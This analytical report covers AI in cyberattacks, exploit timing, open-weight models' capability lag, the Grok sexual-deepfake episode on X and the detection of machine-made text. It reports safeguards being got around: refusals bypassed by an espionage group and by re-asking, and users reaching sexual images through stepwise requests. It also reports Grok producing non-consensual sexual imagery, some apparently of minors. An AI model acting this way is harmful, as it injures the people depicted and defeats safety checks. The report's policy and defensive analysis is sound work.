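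Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, writes that 8% of the threat reporting that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described threats in which AI played a working part. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, calls this 8% of "incidents", but Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 also refers to "tracked reporting". The difference matters because one dramatic attack can produce dozens of reports, while a routine one can produce none.

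AI use also tends to leave no trace. A victim's logs show which commands ran, and a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The AI company sees the requests but often not the damage. If the attackers downloaded their model, no company sees the requests either. This problem affects the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited analyses by AI companies when it noted growing evidence of AI in real attacks.

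Nobody has measured how often investigators miss AI in an attack, or how much more likely people are to write up an attack when they can see that AI was involved, so the 8% is compatible with AI being rare in attacks or quite common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators recognize AI in only one in five of the attacks that involve it. If reports were a fair sample of attacks, 8% of reports would then mean that 40% of attacks involve AI. But AI is newsworthy, and if visible AI makes people three times as likely to write up an attack, only 2.8% of attacks visibly involve AI. Allowing for both distortions, the true share would be about 14%.

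### More flaws, but few more that attackers use

Counting exploited flaws doesn't require identifying which attacks used AI. As Dontje reported, CVEs rose by 105% in a year while entries in the KEV catalog rose by 37%. Rosendahl (2026) adds in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that KEV entries had risen by 30% the year before. If they had risen by 30% again, the latest total would have been only about 5% lower.

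There is also little sign of a surge in zero-days. Of the flaws from 2026 in the catalog, 29% entered it on the day they became public, about two percentage points more than in 2025. A third of the exploited flaws were from 2025 or earlier, which suggests that attackers still make heavy use of flaws that people should have patched long ago.

So attackers are exploiting new flaws at a far lower rate than defenders are finding them, which fits Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws at Glasswing's partners did not change. But the catalog is a poor guide to harm because it counts flaws, not victims. If AI let a gang use one flaw to attack 10,000 hospitals instead of 100, the catalog would still have one entry. A break-in with a stolen password adds no entry, and one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into most of its known victims' systems with stolen login keys.

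### Three days, zero days or 298 days

If AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use should be shrinking. Published estimates of that time differ enormously.

Rapid7 found an average of three days for serious flaws. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, cites a median of zero days for 2025. Mayoral-Vilches, one of the researchers behind the Hack The Box matches, again recommends defensive AI agents. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response center, combined several public databases in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) and found a median of 298 days.

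| Source | What it covers | Time from disclosure to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7's data | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in one quarter | 3 days on average |
| Mayoral-Vilches | The 2025 flaws among 3,549 pairs of a CVE and an exploit | Median of 0 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 flaws of all ages with exploitation recorded after disclosure | Median of 298 days |

Rapid7's sample seems to contain hardly any flaws that attackers were slow to exploit. Rapid7 reports that 71% of the exploitation happened within a week. If its three-day average is a mean, the other 29% took at most about ten days on average, even if attackers exploited all the rest on the day of disclosure. Either the "average" is really a median, or the sample leaves out flaws that attackers took months to exploit.

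In the series that Mayoral-Vilches cites, the median time to exploit a flaw falls from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. Part of this fall would appear even if attackers never got any faster, because the recent flaws that will take longest to exploit haven't been exploited yet and so are missing from the median.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws published each year, and always at the same pace:

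| First use by attackers | Flaws |
|---|---|
| On the day of disclosure | 35 |
| During the next 30 days | 10 |
| Later in the first year | 15 |
| After the first year | 40 |

Someone who looks back after ten years sees all 100 flaws, with a median time to exploitation of about five months. Someone who looks back after one year sees only 60, and attackers used 35 of those immediately, so the median is zero. The share exploited on the first day also appears to rise, from 35% to 58%. Mayoral-Vilches cites a similar rise, from 19% to 54%, in the share of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure.

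A fairer method would calculate the share of each year's published flaws that attackers had used within, say, 30 days of publication. The total would include flaws nobody ever used, and each year's flaws would be tracked for the same length of time.

Incomplete data probably explain less of the drop between 2018 and 2021, since slow attackers have had years to exploit even the newer of those flaws. That drop may reflect a real change, but AI models couldn't yet write good exploits in 2021, and Mayoral-Vilches agrees that the window was closing before AI agents arrived.

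### What counts as an exploitation date

Such figures can easily be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, on October 28, 2026, included 5,620 exploitation dates. When they traced each date to its source, they found that 2,225 of them, or 40%, came from Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploit code. A program that gathered the data had recorded each publication of code as an attack, even though published code may not work and attackers may never use it.

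Correcting this one mistake cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Among flaws patched after exploitation, the median wait for a patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. Another catalog had filled in 375 of its dates with the publication date of the flaw's CVE entry. Leaving those dates uncorrected would have more than doubled the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have exploited before disclosure.

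About two thirds of the 3,756 corrected dates are when a catalog listed the flaw, not when someone attacked it. Only 875 come from a direct observation, such as an attempt on a decoy server. Catalogs sometimes add hundreds of old flaws in a day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy left those days out when they calculated their median of 298 days, but any listing can still come long after the first attack. Their median is therefore probably too long, whereas the zero-day median is probably too short.

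The first attack may also go unnoticed for a long time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mention an older study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaws were disclosed, and the number of attacks then rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

These figures show that attackers exploit some serious flaws within days, but they can't show whether AI has made attackers faster. The hypothetical hospital takes two months to install a patch, so it makes little difference there whether an exploit for one of these flaws comes after three days or 30.

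### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Attackers who want an unsupervised model can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls much the same thing preparation time.

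The usual way to estimate the head start is to take the best open-weight model and find how long ago the best closed models did equally well. AISI estimated four to seven months in July 2026. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated six to seven months for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found in December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo about six.

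| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | An index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |

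The best open-weight models seem to be somewhat further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results consistent with this and gives a general lag of four months in May 2026. A model's rank on ordinary benchmarks can therefore make it look more dangerous than it is. In July, for example, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found it well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

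Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest of these, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Safeguards did little to hinder the attacks. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, so AISI asked again.

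### An average is not a deadline

A six-month lag is an average, so some abilities may reach attackers much sooner. A model might be two months behind at turning a patch into an exploit and ten months behind at moving through a large network, which averages to six. A hospital with an unpatched X-ray program would then be in danger after two months.

These estimates are also based on past lags, so they can mislead after a sudden jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 50 in February and the next scores 80 in April. An open-weight model reaches 50 in June, so the measured lag is four months. But if open-weight models improve by three points a month, they won't reach 80 until the following April, a year after the closed model did. AISI warned about this in July because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made an unusually large jump and nobody knew how soon open-weight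 models would match it.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither finished the hardest one. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, so it took four to five months to match at least part of Claude Mythos 5's capability.

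The next table uses this to estimate the head start that Anthropic gave defenders, assuming that Mythos Preview was no better at such attacks than Mythos 5 and that attackers got a comparable model in November. The last column subtracts two months for installing patches, as in the earlier formula.

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Head start | Time left for writing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
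| Glasswing's launch partners | April | 7 months | 5 months |
| Organizations added later | June | 5 months | 3 months |
| Claude Security's business customers | August | 3 months | 1 month |
| Everyone else | None | None | None |

The lag between the models was the same for everyone, but each group's head start depended on when Anthropic gave it access. Most defenders had a short head start or none.

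Some attackers may not have had to wait until November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available in October, before anyone could download it. GPT-5.5 had been public since April, and attackers could use it if they got around its refusals, as the espionage group had done with Claude. Others can steal a company's access to an AI service, or build a better search system around an older model, as Fort proposed for defenders. Everyone can get an ability once an open-weight model has it, but the most skilled attackers can get it sooner.

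The ability to turn patches into exploits has already spread to open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Users couldn't have protected themselves by updating promptly, because no update was available yet.

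Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. Uren was right about the long run, since no restriction by one company could have kept the ability from attackers for good. But no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks until the autumn, and the companies with access to Mythos published thousands of fixes in the meantime.

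### Companies that patch slowly

A company that takes eight months to install a patch gets nothing from a seven-month head start. The trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe are roughly in this position. The scarcity of skilled attackers used to protect them, but cheap AI labor removes that protection.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on a small manufacturer has a 5% chance of bringing in $100,000, so it is worth $5,000 on average. If it takes $20,000 of a skilled person's time, a sensible criminal won't attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though the manufacturer's software and its owners' habits haven't changed.

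According to Murphy and Stone, companies like this tend to spend much more on security after an attack. By then it is too late to use a head start. The companies also bear only part of the damage, so they have less reason to prevent it. If criminals publish customers' personal details, for example, the customers suffer much of the harm.

The defenders' lead can even make a company that is slow to install patches less safe, because each published patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Attackers can now sometimes use a downloadable model to turn a patch into an exploit for about $1,000, and that exploit may work against every other company that hasn't installed the patch.

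Faster organizations give slower ones some protection. When Google repairs its servers, a small business that keeps its files on them is safer without having done anything. But Murphy and Stone point out that many such customers also run their own software and equipment, which they have to protect themselves.

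## Content moderation: sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

Slow patching is less of a problem in content moderation because a social network can update its filters for all its users at once, as webmail providers do, though how soon it does so depends on the company that runs it. In December 2025 the social network X began to fill with sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures of real people undressed or in sexual poses. The AI system Grok made them. Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same holding company as X, so one owner controlled both the tool that made the pictures and the site that published them.

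### Three tools for finding forbidden pictures

The simplest tool compares each upload with fingerprints of known forbidden pictures. The cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic published for its secret flaws change completely if a single letter changes. Fingerprints for pictures have to stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the file. One basic method works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to nine pixels wide and eight high, in shades of gray.
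2. In each row, write a 1 where a pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbor and a 0 where it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits.
3. Compare the digits with every fingerprint on the list.
4. Report a match if no more than, say, ten digits differ.

If the digits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 of them, and would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons. (With a million pictures on the list, that is still a false match for one upload in 100, so real systems use longer fingerprints.)

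Fingerprint matching can stop people from reposting a known deepfake but not from making new ones, because it only recognizes pictures that somebody has already found and listed. A picture that an AI system has just made isn't on any list, and neither is the holiday photo that the system edited. Loosening the match doesn't help, because the edited picture resembles the original photo more than anything on the list.

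A trained classifier can recognize pictures that nobody has listed. Like a spam filter, it learns from examples that people have sorted, then gives each new picture a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the platform removes the picture or sends it to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent pictures. A new rule usually requires new examples. A classifier cannot determine whether the woman in a picture agreed to it, however many examples it learns from.

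The third tool is a language model that takes in the written policy, the post and the surrounding conversation, and returns a decision with reasons. Moderators can change the rule by rewriting a sentence. The model can also use context, such as a user's request for changes to a stranger's photo. It costs more per post than a classifier, so one sensible use is to recheck posts that cheaper tools flag.

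### When violations are rare

Suppose a million posts contain 100 violations. A classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Both rates sound good, but the result is

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct flags

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false flags

so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. A platform that deleted everything flagged would remove 105 innocent posts for each violation. If people checked the flags at a minute each, they would need about 168 hours to confirm 95 violations.

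A second check helps a good deal. If another tool with the same accuracy checked the flagged posts and its errors were independent, about 90 violations and 100 innocent posts would remain flagged. Real tools tend to misclassify the same posts, so the improvement would be smaller.

The rarity of violations makes moderation difficult as much as the classifier does. For a few weeks, however, sexual deepfakes were common on X.

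### How the pictures spread

The fullest timeline is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canadian privacy law that relies partly on the two companies' own statements. When users mention the @Grok account in a public conversation, it posts its reply there. It has been able to edit pictures since around April 2025. A month later, the news site 404 Media reported that people were using it to undress women in photos.

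| Date | Event | Days since the button |
|---|---|---|
| December 23–24, 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's | 0 |
| December 28 | X starts its crisis protocol | 4 |
| December 31 | Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | 7 |
| January 8, 2026 | X limits picture-making through @Grok to paying users, and xAI blocks requests there for sexual deepfakes | 15 |
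| January 14 | xAI extends the block to the other versions of Grok | 21 |
| May 19 | US platforms must start removing reported intimate images within 48 hours | 146 |

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged after Musk's post. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after.

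*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the steps that making and sharing a deepfake used to take. A person had to get a suitable tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the picture in private and then find somewhere to publish it. With @Grok, a single public reply did all of this. One of the largest earlier deepfake forums held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

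### What the estimates count

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexual, and each used a different definition.

| Who counted | Pictures examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
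| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in "minimal attire" | 53% |

The *Times* used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Applying the share it found to 4.4 million pictures gives 1.8 million sexual pictures of women. The Center, a nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over an earlier study, found 12,995 sexualized pictures in its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center scaled this up to about 3 million. The third count comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

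The estimates range from 1.8 to 3 million mostly because they use different definitions and some are more cautious than others. None of the three definitions requires the person shown to be real or unwilling, so the totals probably include some pictures of invented people and some that users made of themselves. The totals count pictures, and nobody knows how many people those pictures show.

Counts of children need even more care. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which is usually a legal category. The Center's definition is wider because it includes children in swimwear, and an extrapolation from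 101 images doesn't give a minimum.

AI Forensics reported that 2% of its pictures showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's rate, but it includes fully dressed children and some adults aged 18, and Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. The most serious material was on a dark web forum. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, describes criminal images of girls found there in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). The forum's users said they had made the images with Grok, and the charity reports this only as their claim.

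### Could the companies have acted sooner?

The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they already had filters, classifiers and lists of fingerprints of known images, and that "adversarial users" got around them with innocent-sounding words. This is believable, though only a partial explanation. The lists could not catch new images, and a filter that looks for words such as "child" misses requests that avoid them.

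But xAI didn't have to guess from the request what the picture would look like. Grok had to make each picture before posting it, so xAI could have checked the result. The *Times* showed that this was feasible when it sorted half a million of the pictures with two existing models within weeks. The rarity problem had also nearly vanished. The next table applies the classifier from the earlier example to a million items in three settings:

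| Setting | Share of violations | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented posts | 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Grok's pictures, at 3% | 3% | 28,500 | 9,700 | 75% |
| Grok's pictures in early January, at 41% | 41% | 389,500 | 5,900 | 98.5% |

A classifier far too inaccurate to delete ordinary posts automatically would have worked very well for screening @Grok's image edits in January. Its mistakes would also have done less harm, because someone whose harmless edit is blocked loses a picture that took seconds to request, while a wrongly deleted post may be a person's work or testimony.

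An even simpler remedy was to switch the feature off. Limiting it to paying users on January 8 required no image recognition, and the companies could have stopped all editing through @Grok on December 28 while they worked on better filters. They waited 11 days, and for most of that time Grok posted about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day.

The companies had also passed up earlier chances to add stronger safeguards. In an assessment before the episode, xAI listed sexual exploitation as a possible misuse but rated the risk of occasional sexual deepfakes as low. One of its remedies was to limit requests from people who weren't logged in, which does nothing about @Grok because everyone who uses it has an account. xAI didn't assess @Grok separately because it saw @Grok as only another way to reach existing features, overlooking that @Grok published its pictures automatically. The Privacy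 Commissioner of Canada concluded that the companies could have built in strong safeguards from the start at comparable cost.

So the delay was mostly a choice, at least in the sense that the companies had a working remedy and didn't use it. Their reasons are harder to establish. Vergnolle argues that the companies removed or never built the safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures. The companies deny ever intending Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

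### What the restrictions achieved

The January restrictions helped. AI Forensics found minimal attire in over half of its first sample, but in close to 10% by January 13 and 14. This is the best available comparison because the same group did both counts, though the counts ended just as xAI extended its block to other versions of Grok.

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the starting number. xAI had no figures for its separate app and website. The companies said the block there began on January 14, but eight days later Conger and colleagues wrote that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private. On X itself, Grok by then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

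Fontana and colleagues measured how much sexualized imagery Grok was still producing. From February 19 to March 27 they collected 2 million public conversations with Grok, and were able to examine 50,041 in which it made a picture. In 1,526 of these, or about 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok supplied it. In 57 cases the users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves. Private individuals made up roughly a quarter of the targets, though the model that categorized the targets was right only about half the time.

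The 3% can't be compared with January's 41% or 65% to measure improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. The figure still shows that the problem outlasted the restrictions. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform.

Nine users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 remaining cases, about 34 each in five weeks. Only paying subscribers were supposed to have the feature by then, so X should have known who these users were and been able to suspend them without a better classifier.

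Other cases were harder to catch because many users reached a sexual picture in small steps. They asked for a change of clothes, then a different material or pose, or supplied a second picture of a costume for Grok to copy. Each request could look harmless on its own. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to consider the whole conversation, including the original photo and the result, which a filter for forbidden words can't do.

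### How accurate was the language model?

Fontana and colleagues used the third kind of tool to find their cases. They gave Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, written instructions to check whether the user in each conversation asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and whether Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person confirmed 1,526 of them, or 58%.

That means it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the innocent conversations. It worked well as a first pass before human review, since the reviewer had to read 2,643 conversations instead of 50,000. Using it to remove content automatically would have been a poor choice, because more than four in ten removals would have been wrong. In a million ordinary posts with 100 violations, the same error rate would produce about 23,000 false flags.

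The number of cases the model missed is uncertain. Three researchers labeled 200 conversations, half flagged and half not, and in that sample the model caught over 98% of the real cases. Those figures are consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. There were about 47,400 unflagged conversations in total, so if 1% of them were real cases, the model missed about 470 and caught only three quarters of all real cases. One miss is too few to estimate the rate well, so the true number could be far lower or several times higher.

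The human labelers also disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate, and sometimes about whether they showed a real person. A tool can't be shown to be more accurate than the judgments used to grade it, so on these questions a platform's "error rate" partly measures disagreement between people.

### Eleven months of investigations

The first governments to act blocked Grok outright, Indonesia on January 10 and Malaysia a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks. Regulators that had to prove a breach of the law took much longer to act.

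Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on January 12 and tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as open, with no provisional decision. Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content to finish sooner. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

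The European Commission opened its case on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not decided the case by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced the ones it has.

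In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that the companies had broken the law and recommended that they suspend Grok's image generation until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to yearly outside audits.

Outsiders had trouble gathering their own evidence. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data under the DSA, so they collected public conversations through accounts that probably broke X's rules. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X also blocked his organization's research and that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok. Restricting one company's generator does not stop people from uploading pictures they made elsewhere.

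### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

For those pictures, the main remedy is removal after publication. Under the US Take It Down Act, platforms must remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty also covers known identical copies and took effect on May 19, 2026 (FTC, 2026), over four months after the images spread widely on X. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, reminded 15 large companies of the deadline, including X. It also sent letters to sites that undress people in photos, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

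Fingerprint matching suits the duty to remove copies. Once a victim has reported a picture, a platform can find every identical copy in moments and block new uploads of it. X could have used this in January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on January 15. Even where X had removed a post, the picture could still be opened at its direct URL.

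At January's rate, however, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualized images in the 48 hours before the first removal was due, and someone would have had to find and report each one. The Act's definition also centers on nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside it.

A legal duty can still change how a platform treats reports. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reported sexual images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. X evidently could act fast, and copyright law gave it a reason to. Such laws may not reduce the number of deepfakes people make, however. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study of three forums where people make deepfakes, which found no drop in activity after a new US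 law.

This speed is likely to cause wrongful removals. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. Even if a platform thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $530, far more than most single posts are worth. The Act also shields platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith. The cheapest policy is therefore to remove almost anything somebody reports, including a news photo or a picture that its subject posted willingly. The FTC has a website for complaints about pictures that platforms failed to remove, but it has not announced one for wrongful removals, so official complaint figures may omit them.

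The DSA gives more protection to people whose posts are removed. Platforms must give a reason, say whether they used automation, and offer an appeal that a machine alone can't decide. Appeal results are a weak guide to how accurate removals are, though. Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 200 of the removals, and the platform restores 100 posts. If everyone with a good case appealed, the error rate was 1%. If the appealed removals were typical, it was 50%. Someone would have to recheck a random sample of removals to find out which figure is closer.

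Moderation can also be fast but inaccurate. In October, Ofcom acknowledged that X was responding faster to reports of hate and terrorist content but questioned how effectively it was removing the illegal material, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports.

Defenses also become less effective when the people they target keep changing tactics. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission complains, among other things, that Meta failed to introduce or adapt ways of detecting fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically, on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged through four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the findings.

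## Detecting machine-made text, images and video, from GPT-2 onward

A moderator can remove a threat without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, but people who fight disinformation have often started by trying to find out, because AI lets one person produce false articles or fake videos in bulk. OpenAI made an early attempt to prepare for such misuse in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions.

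### Six months to build a detector

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI spread the release over nine months. The first version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

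In May OpenAI also published sample texts from all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding. Researchers could train a detector on the largest version's output about six months before OpenAI released it. Students at Brown University shortened this head start by building and publishing a similar model in the meantime.

OpenAI's simplest detector, which looked at single words and pairs of words, was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. By November, a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model designed for analyzing text, reached about 95% on the largest version. That is still too low for removing posts automatically when people write most of them. Detectors also lost accuracy easily. One fell to 76% when OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and left the detector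 unchanged.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. That makes it hard to tell whether delaying its release prevented any, and OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring public forums could miss governments and skilled criminals. It concluded that detectors that look only at the text would fail once models imitated human writing perfectly, and recommended also using metadata, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

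A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Grover against Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, argued for releasing text generators to the public so that defenders could use them to detect machine-written text. They had built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. Paid raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it. The researchers then trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 human ones. It classified 92% of new articles correctly, while the best other detectors reached 73%.

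The comparison overstates Grover's advantage, because the winning Grover detector had 1.5 billion parameters and the non-Grover detectors had at most 355 million. With 355 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5% and GPT-2 scored 70.1%, so size explains more than half of the advantage. OpenAI's results also partly contradict the argument, because RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity did.

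Zellers and colleagues also tested how well a detector could handle an unfamiliar generator. When they gave it only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover model, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Adding thousands of articles from a weaker version raised accuracy to about 78%. Someone with a new generator therefore has an advantage until defenders collect samples of its output, which is why OpenAI's early samples from GPT-2 were useful.

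### From 26% to 97%

OpenAI published another detector in January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, so a flag only about tripled the odds that a text was AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

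These results are now out of date because the best text detectors have improved greatly. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors in 2025. BFI's summary of their study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. An open-source detector built on RoBERTa, the model OpenAI had used in 2019, wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of human text.

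Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026, using passages of about 500 words. The human-written passages all date from before 2022.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI text missed | AI text in a given author's style missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
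| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

A detector that makes no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. For the last column, Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked it to write something new in the same style. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This column is the most relevant to disinformation, because people who write disinformation have good reason to ask for a human style.

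General-purpose models have caught up with specialized detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a simple instruction and one document at a time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the specialized detector Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.) The models did worse on human writing that AI had rewritten or polished. On a smaller sample of these texts, the best models recognized 77% to 81%.

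This helps defenders who can pay for the newest models. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27 per 1,000 documents, so a website that checked a million documents a day would pay $27,000 a day. But attackers can use the same models to test their own text and rewrite it until it passes. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up well against one commercial rewriting tool. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's scores collapsed against a different tool, and that it barely agreed with GPTZero about the rewritten texts.

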